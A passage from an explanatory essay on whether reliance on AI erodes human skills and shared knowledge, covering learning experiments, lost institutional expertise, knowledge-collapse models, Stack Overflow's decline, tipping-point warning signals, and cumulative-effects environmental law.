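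Anthropic's trial with programmers also found that using AI reduced learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 people two tasks using an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 0.74 standard deviations, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

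The largest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. A typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for a typical AI user, and so had more practice at fixing them. Losing this skill is worrying because programmers need it to check code that AI has written.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used AI. Those who asked it for explanations or asked only conceptual questions averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach. Those who left the coding or debugging to AI averaged between 24% and 39%. The group without AI averaged about 65%, so using AI did not always come with less learning. But only two to seven people used each approach, and they chose it themselves, so more motivated people may have asked better questions.

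Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after using AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. In their first experiment, people who had solved fraction problems with AI later got 57% of the test problems right without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. However, the researchers had excluded participants who solved too few practice problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants pass that check.

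A second experiment measured everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank, with AI users scoring 71% and the group without AI 77%. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people gave up on a problem was not. About 61% of the AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people scored 65%. Those who asked for hints scored 76%, almost the same as the group without AI.

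*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also links weaker learning to help that replaces a person's own reasoning. People used AI more when asking cost less, which suggests that a small change in a product's design could affect how much its users learn.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the losses accumulate. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, come closer to showing this, with 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary school students. They compared the change in students' results after starting to use AI with the results of students who had not yet started. Homework scores rose by 18% and homework time fell by 30%, but monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. Scores in the high school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared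 only after about two years.

The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* explains why few people noticed the drop. Each teacher usually saw a student in only one subject, where such a drop was not unusual. The county average took until June 2025 to fall by about 10%, because few students had used AI for long enough before then. Early adopters showed signs of adapting, but their losses persisted.

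This is the strongest evidence here that a loss of skill can build up while ordinary measures look good. But the students decided when to start using AI, so this was not an experiment. If some turned to AI because they were already falling behind, the comparison would overstate how much of their decline it caused. The evidence also doesn't show that the students could not catch up. Even if a student could learn the material a year later, they might have missed a university place by then.

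AI can also help people learn. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues built an AI tutor into exercises that students had to master before moving on (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026). The gains on a delayed test were only marginally statistically significant, and were mostly on material the students had practised. Oreopoulos told The Hechinger Report that there were "at least some hints" of a benefit over having no AI.

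These results give developers a reason to test for deskilling even if they would never hold back a model over it. Switching students to a tutoring mode is easy, and Bastani and colleagues' experiment shows that it can prevent most of the immediate harm. A developer could test such a mode before release, but would need much longer studies to know whether the benefit lasted.

### Institutions with nobody left to teach

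A student who has learned too little can still go back to a teacher, unless the teachers are gone. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi consider that possibility in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed weapons designers and concluded that the designers' judgement depended heavily on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people cannot fully write down and usually pass on by working together.

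MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every designer retired without training a successor, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work. The early history of the bomb supports them. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the American project. Both countries still took longer than the United States to build and test their first bomb. But they also had to build factories and produce nuclear material, so the need for tacit knowledge explains only some of the delay.

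The United States later lost a narrower skill of this kind. In *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension Program* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported that the nuclear weapons agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish old warheads. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Engineers learned to make the material again, after delays and at considerable cost. A wealthy government with time to spare could therefore reverse the loss, but a small company facing the same delay might not have survived.

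A simple model shows why the number of remaining experts matters. Suppose an institution needs 100 experts, training takes five years, and each expert can train one person at a time. If nobody leaves, the number of experts doubles every five years. Starting with *E* experts, the institution needs about

5 × log₂(100/*E*) years

to rebuild.

| Experts remaining | Time to rebuild to 100 |
|---|---|
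| 50 | 5 years |
| 25 | 10 years |
| 10 | 17 years |
| 1 | 33 years |
| 0 | Nobody can begin the training |

If the institution can manage for only ten years without a full staff, the loss becomes practically irreversible once fewer than 25 experts remain. If each expert could train three people at once, that threshold would fall to about six. AI tutors might help experts train that many people in some skills, which would make the loss of those skills easier to reverse.

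An institution can approach this limit without noticing, because hiring fewer beginners takes years to affect the number of experts. A hypothetical firm hires ten people a year, all of whom stay for 40 years. Of its 400 staff, the 300 with at least ten years' experience count as experts. Then AI takes over the beginners' work, and the firm hires nobody for ten years.

At the end of that decade the firm still has 300 experts, because earlier recruits have gained experience as fast as older staff have retired. Over the next ten years the number falls to 200, even if the firm resumes normal hiring immediately. A manager who counted only experts would see no problem until the hiring freeze was over.

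*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the data on AI use. Companies can see people applying skills they already have, but know much less about whether people are forming new ones. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

Some evidence suggests that employers are hiring fewer beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records to compare jobs by how much of the work AI can do. In the first version of their paper, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the exposed jobs had held steady or grown.

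Economists disagree about the cause. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both changes would also have hurt young programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline after leaving out technology firms and accounting for changes that affected all of a firm's workers. But in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on the earnings or hours of Danish workers in exposed occupations. Both results can be true, since hiring fewer beginners might barely affect the average worker.

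Even if AI caused the whole American decline, a 13% drop in young workers would not mean the profession was lost. Most beginners would still be learning, and employers could hire more of them again while they still had people to teach them. The weapons cases come closest to showing a point at which the loss of skill is practically irreversible, but those skills declined because governments stopped production. The hiring figures show how AI could move an institution towards such a point, but not that any institution has reached it.

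Institutions can also protect the supply of skilled people by requiring some work without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice website that does not enforce limits on AI. Some went on to elite competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with the qualifying rounds selecting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice. Such selection would help employers find skilled beginners but would not by itself produce more of them.

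### Skills worth giving up

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Few programmers can write the numerical instructions that a processor runs, and hardly anyone needs them to. People could use the time it takes to maintain an old skill to learn a more useful one. Shen and Tamkin similarly designed their quiz to test the skills needed to understand and check a program. They left out questions on writing code because programmers can easily correct small mistakes in wording with AI or a web search.

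The objection is strongest if AI does the job better than people, rarely fails and can be supervised without the old skill. Patients benefit when more adenomas are found, whether by a doctor or by AI. If AI reliably raised detection and was always available, a hospital might reasonably accept some decline in what its doctors could do alone. The Polish results do not support accepting that decline, because detection with AI was no better than the doctors' earlier performance without it.

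It can also be hard to predict which skills people will need again. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have replaced it. The academy brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Restoring it was fairly easy because merchant navy officers had kept learning the skill, so there were still teachers and courses.

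A profession can therefore train only some of its members in a skill without making the loss of that skill irreversible. In the model above, an institution that could wait ten years for a full staff would need to keep 25 experts who still taught and practised, instead of 100. An institution that might need the skill within a day would have to keep enough experts for an emergency.

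## Whether shared knowledge can erode past recovery

A profession that loses a skill can sometimes relearn it from outsiders who kept it. Shared knowledge might be harder to restore, because people would have less reliable knowledge to work from. But even a long and serious decline can be reversible. The critics' charge would hold here only if the decline passed a point after which removing its cause no longer brought the knowledge back.

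### Tipping points and hysteresis

In a clear, shallow lake, plants on the bottom hold down the mud and limit the growth of algae. As more fertiliser runs in from nearby farms, the water may stay clear for years. Then algae block the light, the plants die and the lake turns cloudy. The amount of fertiliser that triggers this change is a tipping point.

Suppose the lake turns cloudy at 100 units of fertiliser a year. If farmers then cut back to 95, the water stays cloudy because the plants that kept it clear have gone. They may have to cut back to 40 before the plants can return. This gap between the level that clouds the lake and the level that lets it recover is called hysteresis.

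If shared knowledge erodes without a tipping point, a society could recover by using AI less or differently. If it erodes with hysteresis, the society would have to do much more than reverse its last change in how it used AI. The loss would be irreversible if even giving up AI altogether did not restore the knowledge.

### Cheap summaries and rare ideas

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a community that chooses between cheap AI summaries and expensive original sources. He represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each round works as follows:

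1. Each of 25 people consults original sources, which can turn up any idea, or an AI system, which turns up only ideas near the middle, or learns nothing.
2. Their findings enter a common pool, and the latest 100 findings make up public knowledge.
3. People earn more if their finding brings public knowledge closer to the truth.
4. They see what each kind of source earned and adjust their expectations before choosing again.

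The value of a finding is

*H*(before) − *H*(after)

where *H* is the distance between public knowledge and the truth. It is 0 if they match exactly and 1 if they have nothing in common, so a finding that cuts the distance from 0.5 to 0.4 is worth 0.1.

Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and judges how much there is to know from existing public knowledge. After nine generations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth was 0.09 when AI was no cheaper than original sources, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price.

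People in this model have a good reason to look for rare ideas, since a neglected idea adds more to public knowledge than a familiar one. Knowledge narrows when they notice this too slowly, or when AI is so cheap that they choose it anyway. Learning faster about the value of rare ideas offsets part of the price difference. Knowledge narrows very little when the AI system leaves out only the very rarest ideas.

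Peterson's results show no tipping point. The distance grows as AI gets cheaper, and he does not test whether making AI expensive again would bring the rare ideas back. Without new generations, knowledge narrows to a stable level, so the progressive loss depends on the assumption that young people underestimate how much there is to know. Libraries make this less likely, although Peterson points out that a book is useless if nobody thinks it worth looking up.

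### Advice that discourages learning

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present a model that does have a tipping point. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and adds a little to medical knowledge, but the doctor's reward comes almost entirely from treating the patient.

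AI advice about the patient reduces that reward, so the doctor makes less effort. The decision about this patient may still improve. But if every doctor does the same, doctors collectively learn less, and later doctors have less general knowledge for interpreting the advice.

General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

*X*(next) = 1 / [*v* + 1 / (*X* + *k* × *e*)]

where *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *e* is each person's effort, *k* is how much that effort adds once people pool what they learn, and *v* is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. If *v* is 1 and the stock is 0.5, new learning of 0.5 keeps the stock where it is. If new learning drops to 0.3, the stock falls to 0.44.

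Whether shared knowledge can erode past recovery depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how much people reduce their effort when the reward for learning shrinks. A 10% smaller reward reduces effort by about 10% if the elasticity is 1, and by 41% if it is 5. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that knowledge can get stuck at zero only if the elasticity is above 4.

This number arises because, when knowledge is already scarce, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people's effort falls only to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers. If it is 6, their effort falls to an eighth, and knowledge keeps shrinking.

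The table shows knowledge as a percentage of the maximum the model allows. It uses the model's equations with an elasticity of 5 and invented values for the other parameters.

| How much AI reduces the reward for learning | Fall in effort at a given level of knowledge | Tipping point | Healthy long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 57% |
| 5% | 23% | 10% | 43% |
| 8% | 34% | Knowledge collapses from any level | None |

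As AI improves, the healthy level of knowledge falls and the tipping point rises until they meet, after which knowledge collapses wherever it started. This produces hysteresis, meaning that reversing the improvement in AI may not reverse the collapse. Suppose AI reaches the level in the last row, and knowledge falls to 8% before a government acts. Weakening AI to the level in the middle row would not help, because 8% is still below the tipping point of 10%. Switching off AI advice would work, because without it knowledge recovers from any level above 5%. If knowledge had already fallen to 4%, it would not recover even with AI advice switched off.

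Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI advice can leave people better off, but very accurate advice eventually leaves them worse off. They propose temporarily pausing AI advice to rebuild knowledge, then permanently capping its accuracy.

### What would prevent the collapse

In this model, the trap cannot occur if the elasticity of effort is below 4. AI would still reduce general knowledge, but people could rebuild it by limiting AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic. Better sharing of what people learn also helps, because each person's effort then adds more to general knowledge.

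AI could also produce general knowledge. If it did this at a steady rate, for example by finding mathematical proofs that a computer can check, knowledge could no longer fall to zero, though it could still settle at a low level. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) criticise the main version of the model for assuming that AI cannot do this. They also argue that people may put the effort AI saves them into harder problems, which could add more to shared knowledge than the work AI replaced.

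In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects to the model's assumptions that everyone in a given period is identical and that generations do not overlap, and argues that changing them would alter the results on stability. She has a point, because a few people who kept learning out of curiosity, whatever the reward, would have the same effect in the equation as AI's own discoveries. They would keep shared knowledge from falling to zero, but perhaps not from falling to a low level from which recovery is difficult.

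A more basic disagreement is whether the reward for learning shrinks or grows as shared knowledge declines. In the model with the tipping point, it shrinks, because people with little general knowledge cannot make good use of what they learn. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) assumes that it grows, because worse AI answers give people more reason to find things out for themselves.

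In Le's model, each person can ask an AI model for free or pay a cost *c* to find the right answer, which is worth 1. People rely on AI until its accuracy falls to

1 − *c*

If investigating a question lowers a person's payoff by 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%. When accuracy falls below that level, more people investigate for themselves, and their writing improves the data that developers use to train the next model. Accuracy then recovers, but people end up no better off than they were without AI. If checking an AI answer lowered their payoff by only 0.05, their average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.93.

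| | Peterson | Acemoglu and colleagues | Le |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why people learn | Rare findings earn more | They need to handle their own case | AI answers may be wrong |
| Reward for learning as shared knowledge declines | Grows, but people may notice late | Shrinks | Grows |
| Result | Gradual narrowing, worse with each generation | Collapse past a tipping point if effort is elastic enough | AI accuracy settles at a stable level |
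| What helps | Noticing the value of rare ideas sooner | Professional standards and better sharing | Cheap ways to check answers |

Both kinds of feedback seem plausible. A traveller can easily discover that an AI system gave the wrong opening hours for a museum, but a patient who knows nothing about medicine may not notice that medical advice has got worse. Le's model also treats the cost of finding out as fixed, but that cost could rise if people lost the skills to find out. At a cost of 0.5, accuracy would settle at only 50%.

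Le also trained a series of simple language models on Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When each model learned only from the previous model's output, four-fifths of the rarer words had disappeared from the training text after 12 generations. When a tenth of the text was fresh human writing, about half of these words remained. Keeping all the earlier text preserved them all. Archives can therefore protect rare knowledge from copying errors, but they cannot supply new facts about a changing world.

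### Signs of narrowing

Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's work more alike. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) cites an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write short stories and offered some of them ideas from an AI model. The ideas made individual stories more creative but reduced the variety among them. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essays written with ChatGPT also resembled one another more. Kallel and El Louadi caution that this study was small and short.

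Stories can become more similar without knowledge being lost. The writers could presumably still have thought of other plots, and readers could still find older books. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that the danger comes when a few AI systems become people's main route to information, so that they rarely meet other views. *RAG Collapse* (2026) observes that writers who rely on the same top Google results can similarly narrow what they cover. AI makes such derivative articles much cheaper to produce, but neither argument shows how much narrowing has happened or whether it would last.

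### Fewer public contributions

The clearest change is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), as cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with regions where it was restricted. In July 2026 programmers asked 1,442 questions, about 99% fewer than at the site's monthly peak in 2014, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

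AI cannot explain the whole decline. Poleg notes in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that the number of questions peaked long before generative AI, and Techzine reports that many users blame hostile moderators. But the comparison by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggests that ChatGPT sped up the decline.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined which questions disappeared first. They analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025 and used AI to rate the difficulty of 54,600 of them. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years after it, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The share of questions on rare topics also rose relative to common ones.

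Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge is persisting. But their figures are shares of questions, and the total number of questions fell by 81.5% between December 2024 and December 2025 alone, according to PPC Land. Even if the whole rise in the advanced share had happened during that year, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen by about a third. Programmers are therefore asking fewer difficult questions too, although these have declined more slowly than easy ones.

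Easy questions may also matter to the site's survival. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* quotes a researcher saying that routine questions bring in most of the traffic. If fewer visitors meant fewer people to answer difficult questions, the site might have its own tipping point. That would not necessarily be a tipping point for programming knowledge, because programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats and company documents, where the knowledge would have moved rather than disappeared. The site's existing 24 million questions and 36 million answers also remain useful.

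Wikipedia seems to show a milder version of the same pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that people read and wrote less there on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. In *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026) fitted a model to Wikipedia's growth before and after ChatGPT's release and estimated that AI additions rose while human contributions declined. In their model, the effect on quality depends partly on how strictly editors screen AI text, so a decline in human contributions would not necessarily make Wikipedia less accurate.

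### Evidence in AI's favour

AI can also spread knowledge and help people produce it. Scientists have used it to design new proteins. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which customer-service workers with an AI assistant solved problems faster, and less experienced workers gained most. In another study they cite, professionals who used AI wrote faster and better. *Beyond Code* (2025) suggests, as a possibility and not a finding, that AI translation could help programmers who speak little English join open-source projects, in which volunteers develop software together.

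These benefits don't rule out a long-term decline in shared knowledge. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people stop learning because AI helps them make better decisions today. The studies of workers measured how well people did their jobs, not what they added to public knowledge. For strong evidence against a collapse, researchers would need to show that people used the time they saved to make discoveries, write explanations or check other people's claims.

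AI's effect also depends on how developers design it. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model AI systems that pool people's beliefs and feed them back to the public. Systems trained on local or specialised data improved learning in every modelled case, but replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject.

### Early warning signals

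Ecologists have looked for ways to detect a tipping point before a system reaches it. *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) explains that a system close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small shocks. Suppose a drought harms a lake's plants. If half of the remaining damage heals each month, the lake is more than 90% recovered after four months. If only a tenth heals each month, passing 90% takes 22 months.

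Slow recovery is visible in ordinary data. Each month's figure stays closer to the previous month's, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The figures also swing further from their average because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that recovery slows in the same way as AI approaches the level at which healthy knowledge disappears.

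Researchers could look for it in online communities by measuring how long Wikipedia's volunteers take to clear a backlog of unchecked edits after a major news event, or how quickly a question-and-answer site returns to normal after an outage. They could also check whether people resume asking questions in public when a popular chatbot stops working. Each measurement would describe the resilience of one community, which is only a small part of a society's ability to produce knowledge.

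There are also too few data, since four years of monthly figures provide only 48 observations. If the true autocorrelation were 0.5, an estimate could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction, so a rise to 0.6 would be undetectable. Daily figures would help, but many would record the same few shocks. The method also works best for a system that fluctuates around a stable level while conditions change slowly, whereas Stack Overflow's activity has been falling steeply for years.

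Warning signals have a mixed record in ecology. Carpenter and colleagues (2011) detected them more than a year before a lake's food web changed, but they were causing the change themselves and knew what to look for. Burthe and colleagues (2016) tested two common signals on more than 100 long-term records of marine and freshwater species. A signal preceded an abrupt change in only about one case in ten. In the others, the signal was a false alarm or the change came without warning. This was a demanding test, because some of the changes may not have involved a tipping point.

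Studying only systems that collapsed can make early warning signals seem more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings showed in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) that systems that collapse purely by chance can also appear to show warning signals beforehand, so such studies tend to find signals that could not have predicted the collapse.

False alarms would be a particular problem if tipping points are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 online communities are close to one, and a test flags 4 of them but also wrongly flags a fifth of the other 95. It would raise 23 alarms, 19 of them false. That might justify a closer look at each flagged community, but not a moratorium on AI advice.

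### How far the data are from a threshold

No study has located a tipping point for shared knowledge, or shown that one exists. To find the one in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, researchers would need to know the elasticity of effort, how fast general knowledge becomes outdated, how much private effort adds to it, and how much of it a society has now. Kallel and El Louadi think that field data could provide the elasticity and the rate at which knowledge becomes outdated, but that the contribution of private effort would be very hard to isolate. Nobody has yet measured the elasticity, so nobody knows whether any profession is above the critical value of 4.

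The fourth quantity may be even harder to measure, because a society's stock of general knowledge has no accepted unit. Counts of questions and edits measure what people add in public, not what they know. The 99% fall on Stack Overflow could mean that programmers have stopped producing much of their shared knowledge, or that they now produce it somewhere else.

In the illustrative table, knowledge remains healthy if AI reduces the reward for learning by 5% but collapses if the reduction is 8%. Researchers would also have to measure that reward to within a percentage point or two to tell which situation they were in, and the evidence so far cannot establish whether it has fallen at all.

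## What environmental law learned about cumulative effects

Unlike a society's knowledge, which has no accepted unit, a marsh can be measured in hectares. Even so, people destroyed almost half of the coastal marshland in Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970. The ecologist William Odum explains in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982) that landowners converted hundreds of small plots, and nobody ever decided what should happen to the marshes as a whole.

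Environmental lawyers have worked on the problem of cumulative harm for about fifty years. Their main tool is cumulative effects assessment, in which an assessor judges a project together with past, present and foreseeable other projects. The method is established for the kind of harm that critics of AI testing describe, but its record is poor.

### How an assessment works

Blakley, Noble and MacLean define cumulative effects assessment in *The Scope and Focus of Cumulative Effects and Regional Assessment* as a systematic process for identifying, analysing and evaluating the cumulative effects associated with a project. Since 1995, Canada has required companies proposing projects to carry out these assessments. Details vary between countries, but an assessment usually has six steps. In this invented example, a company wants to open a mine in a valley where caribou live.

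1. **Choose what to protect.** The assessor chooses the caribou herd.
2. **Set boundaries in space and time.** The boundaries follow the herd, not the mine's fence. They take in the 1,000 square kilometres that the caribou use, from before industry arrived until 30 years from now.
3. **Set a baseline.** Before industry arrived, the whole valley was undisturbed.
4. **Add up the projects.** Existing roads, farms and wells have disturbed 300 square kilometres. The mine would disturb 10 more, and other companies have applied to log 25 and to drill for gas on 20. Together they would leave 645.
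5. **Compare the total with a threshold.** Biologists estimate that the herd needs 650 square kilometres to survive.
6. **Assign responsibility.** Somebody has to decide which projects to refuse or shrink, or who must restore damaged land.

The mine would take only 1% of the valley, so an assessor who studied it alone would probably call its effect minor. The full assessment shows that the herd would have 5 square kilometres less land than it needs.

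Refusing any one of the mine, the logging or the gas field would save the herd, so the calculation does not show who should give way. Each company can blame the other two. As Feinberg argued for pollution, an authority has to set a limit on the total and then divide it among the companies.

### The American rule and its removal

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires American federal agencies to study the significant environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. An agency may still approve a harmful project as long as it has considered the harm.

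In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the president, issued regulations telling federal agencies how to assess the environmental effects of their actions. The regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. Such an impact could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions over time. The regulations also barred agencies from making a significant effect seem insignificant by breaking a project into small parts.

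These rules lasted more than forty years, then changed four times in six.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The Council deletes the definition of cumulative impact and tells agencies to consider effects with a reasonably close causal link to the project |
| April 2022 | The Council restores cumulative effects to the regulations |
| February 2025 | The Council announces the withdrawal of all its NEPA regulations, with effect from 11 April |
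| January 2026 | The Council makes the withdrawal final |

*Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the Council on Environmental Quality had relied on a 1977 presidential order for the power to bind other agencies. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the Council concluded that it could no longer keep the regulations. Federal agencies' general duty to add up small harms had therefore depended on an order that a president could revoke. The Council did not argue that cumulative assessment was useless. It received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response.

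The Supreme Court narrowed agencies' duties further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal board that approves railways wrote more than 3,600 pages on the railway's environmental effects. It noted that the line could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. A lower court ruled that the board should have analysed both fully.

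The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to none, though three justices gave their reasons in a separate opinion. According to the majority, NEPA is about the project at hand, so an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if it can foresee them. The majority added that the board did not regulate oil wells or refineries and so was not legally responsible for their effects. The railway's own effects count even if they appear later or elsewhere, as when polluted water flows downstream.

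Kranz and Perls (2025) conclude in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the Eagle County decision narrowed the required scope of environmental reviews. The decision did not expressly abolish cumulative assessment, because it concerned projects that a railway might encourage, not unrelated projects that damage the same habitat. But courts must now give agencies wide latitude in deciding which other projects to include, so it is hard to challenge an agency that leaves them out.

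The majority argued that fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer studies, which delayed or prevented useful projects, including wind and solar farms. This concern also applies to AI. If every developer had to study all its rivals' products before each release, it could spend a lot of scarce testing time on effects it could not change.

NEPA remains in force, but no government-wide regulation now requires cumulative assessment. Agencies follow their own procedures, and more than a dozen had revised theirs by January 2026. In February the Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of federal land, removed its requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*. Agencies can still choose to do the analysis.

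### Ireland's size limits

A 1985 European directive required governments to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects. For some types of project, governments could set thresholds for which ones needed assessment. Ireland set them by area, at 70 hectares for planting a new forest, 50 for extracting peat and 100 for reclaiming land. The European Commission took Ireland to court, arguing that a series of smaller projects could do great damage without anyone assessing them.

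The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999). Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever been assessed, although companies had mechanised the work and were steadily destroying valuable bogs. In the Burren, a limestone landscape known for its plants and ancient remains, a survey had found 59 newly cleared areas totalling 256 hectares. They averaged about 4 hectares each, far below the 100-hectare limit.

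Ireland replied that the clearings covered less than 1% of the Burren. The court still found that together they were likely to have a significant effect, because they had destroyed limestone pavement, vegetation and archaeological remains. The area cleared, though easy to measure, poorly reflected the damage to what people wanted to protect.

Ireland had partly anticipated the problem. Its forestry rule counted a developer's new planting together with any adjacent land the developer had planted in the previous three years. A single company could not easily avoid an assessment by splitting up its forest, but four neighbouring companies could still each plant 69 hectares, 276 in total, without an assessment.

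Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court ruled that the Commission did not need such proof, because the directive was meant to prevent damage and the fault was in the wording of the Irish rules. Similarly, critics of AI testing do not have to wait for harm to accumulate before arguing that a test cannot detect accumulation. But the Commission could point to an existing legal duty to assess significant effects, and it had examples of damaged land.

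The Commission lost its argument about sheep farming, which is especially relevant to AI. It said that intensive sheep farming had seriously degraded 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland, a far larger area than the clearings in the Burren. The court accepted that the growth in sheep farming might harm the environment, but found that the Commission had not shown that grazing counted as a "project" under the directive. Releasing an AI model is a distinct event, like opening a quarry, but relying on one every day is more like grazing, so a law that applies only to releases could miss harm that grows through use.

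After the ruling, Ireland lowered its thresholds for peat and forestry, but twenty years later the European Commission was again taking action over peat extraction, according to Green News' *Commission tackles Ireland on peat extraction problems* (2019). The Commission later referred Ireland to the court again.

### Permits that added up to a breach

In *Yahey v. British Columbia*, a court had to decide whether many separate permits could together breach a treaty. The ancestors of the Blueberry River First Nations, who live in northeastern British Columbia, joined a treaty with the Crown in 1900. It protected their rights to hunt, trap and fish, but allowed the government to take land for purposes such as mining and settlement. Over several decades, the province authorised oil and gas wells, logging, mines, dams and farms across their territory.

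Earlier treaty cases had usually concerned a single permit or regulation. Blueberry River argued that all the projects together had violated the treaty, even though no single project had. The province replied that it could take land under the treaty, that it consulted Blueberry River, and that it already had policies for considering cumulative effects.

In 2021, the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for Blueberry River First Nations. The judge found that the province could take land, but not so much that its members could no longer meaningfully exercise their treaty rights. The judge also found that the province had passed that point, leaving too little suitable land. The province had known about the concerns for at least ten years but still had no enforceable way to assess the total effect or protect those rights.

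*B.C. Supreme Court rules that cumulative effects of industrial development infringed treaty* (Terry, Fortier and colleagues, 2021) describes the ruling for Blueberry River First Nation as the first in which a Canadian court found that cumulative effects infringed treaty rights. The court ordered the province to stop authorising activities that unjustifiably infringed those rights, according to MLT Aikins' *Blueberry River First Nation Wins Treaty Rights Case*. The province also had to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. In 2023 it reached agreements with Blueberry River and other First Nations that reopened land to development but limited new disturbance, according to an article listed in vLex's *Yahey v. British Columbia*.

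The case shows that a court can hold an authority responsible for cumulative harm without blaming any one project. But Blueberry River had advantages that people harmed by AI would often lack: a treaty right that did not weaken as the land changed, a territory that surveyors could map, and a single government that had authorised the developments. Even with these advantages, the judgment came only after the damage had gone too far, which supports the critics' fear that institutions respond late to slow harms.

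The province defended itself by pointing to its policies on cumulative effects, but these did not reliably change its permit decisions. West Coast Environmental Law (2021) describes the province's approach as fragmented, unaccountable and unenforceable. An AI company might similarly defend itself by pointing to its research on chatbot dependence, but that defence would have the same weakness if the findings never affected a release.

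### Why assessments have often failed

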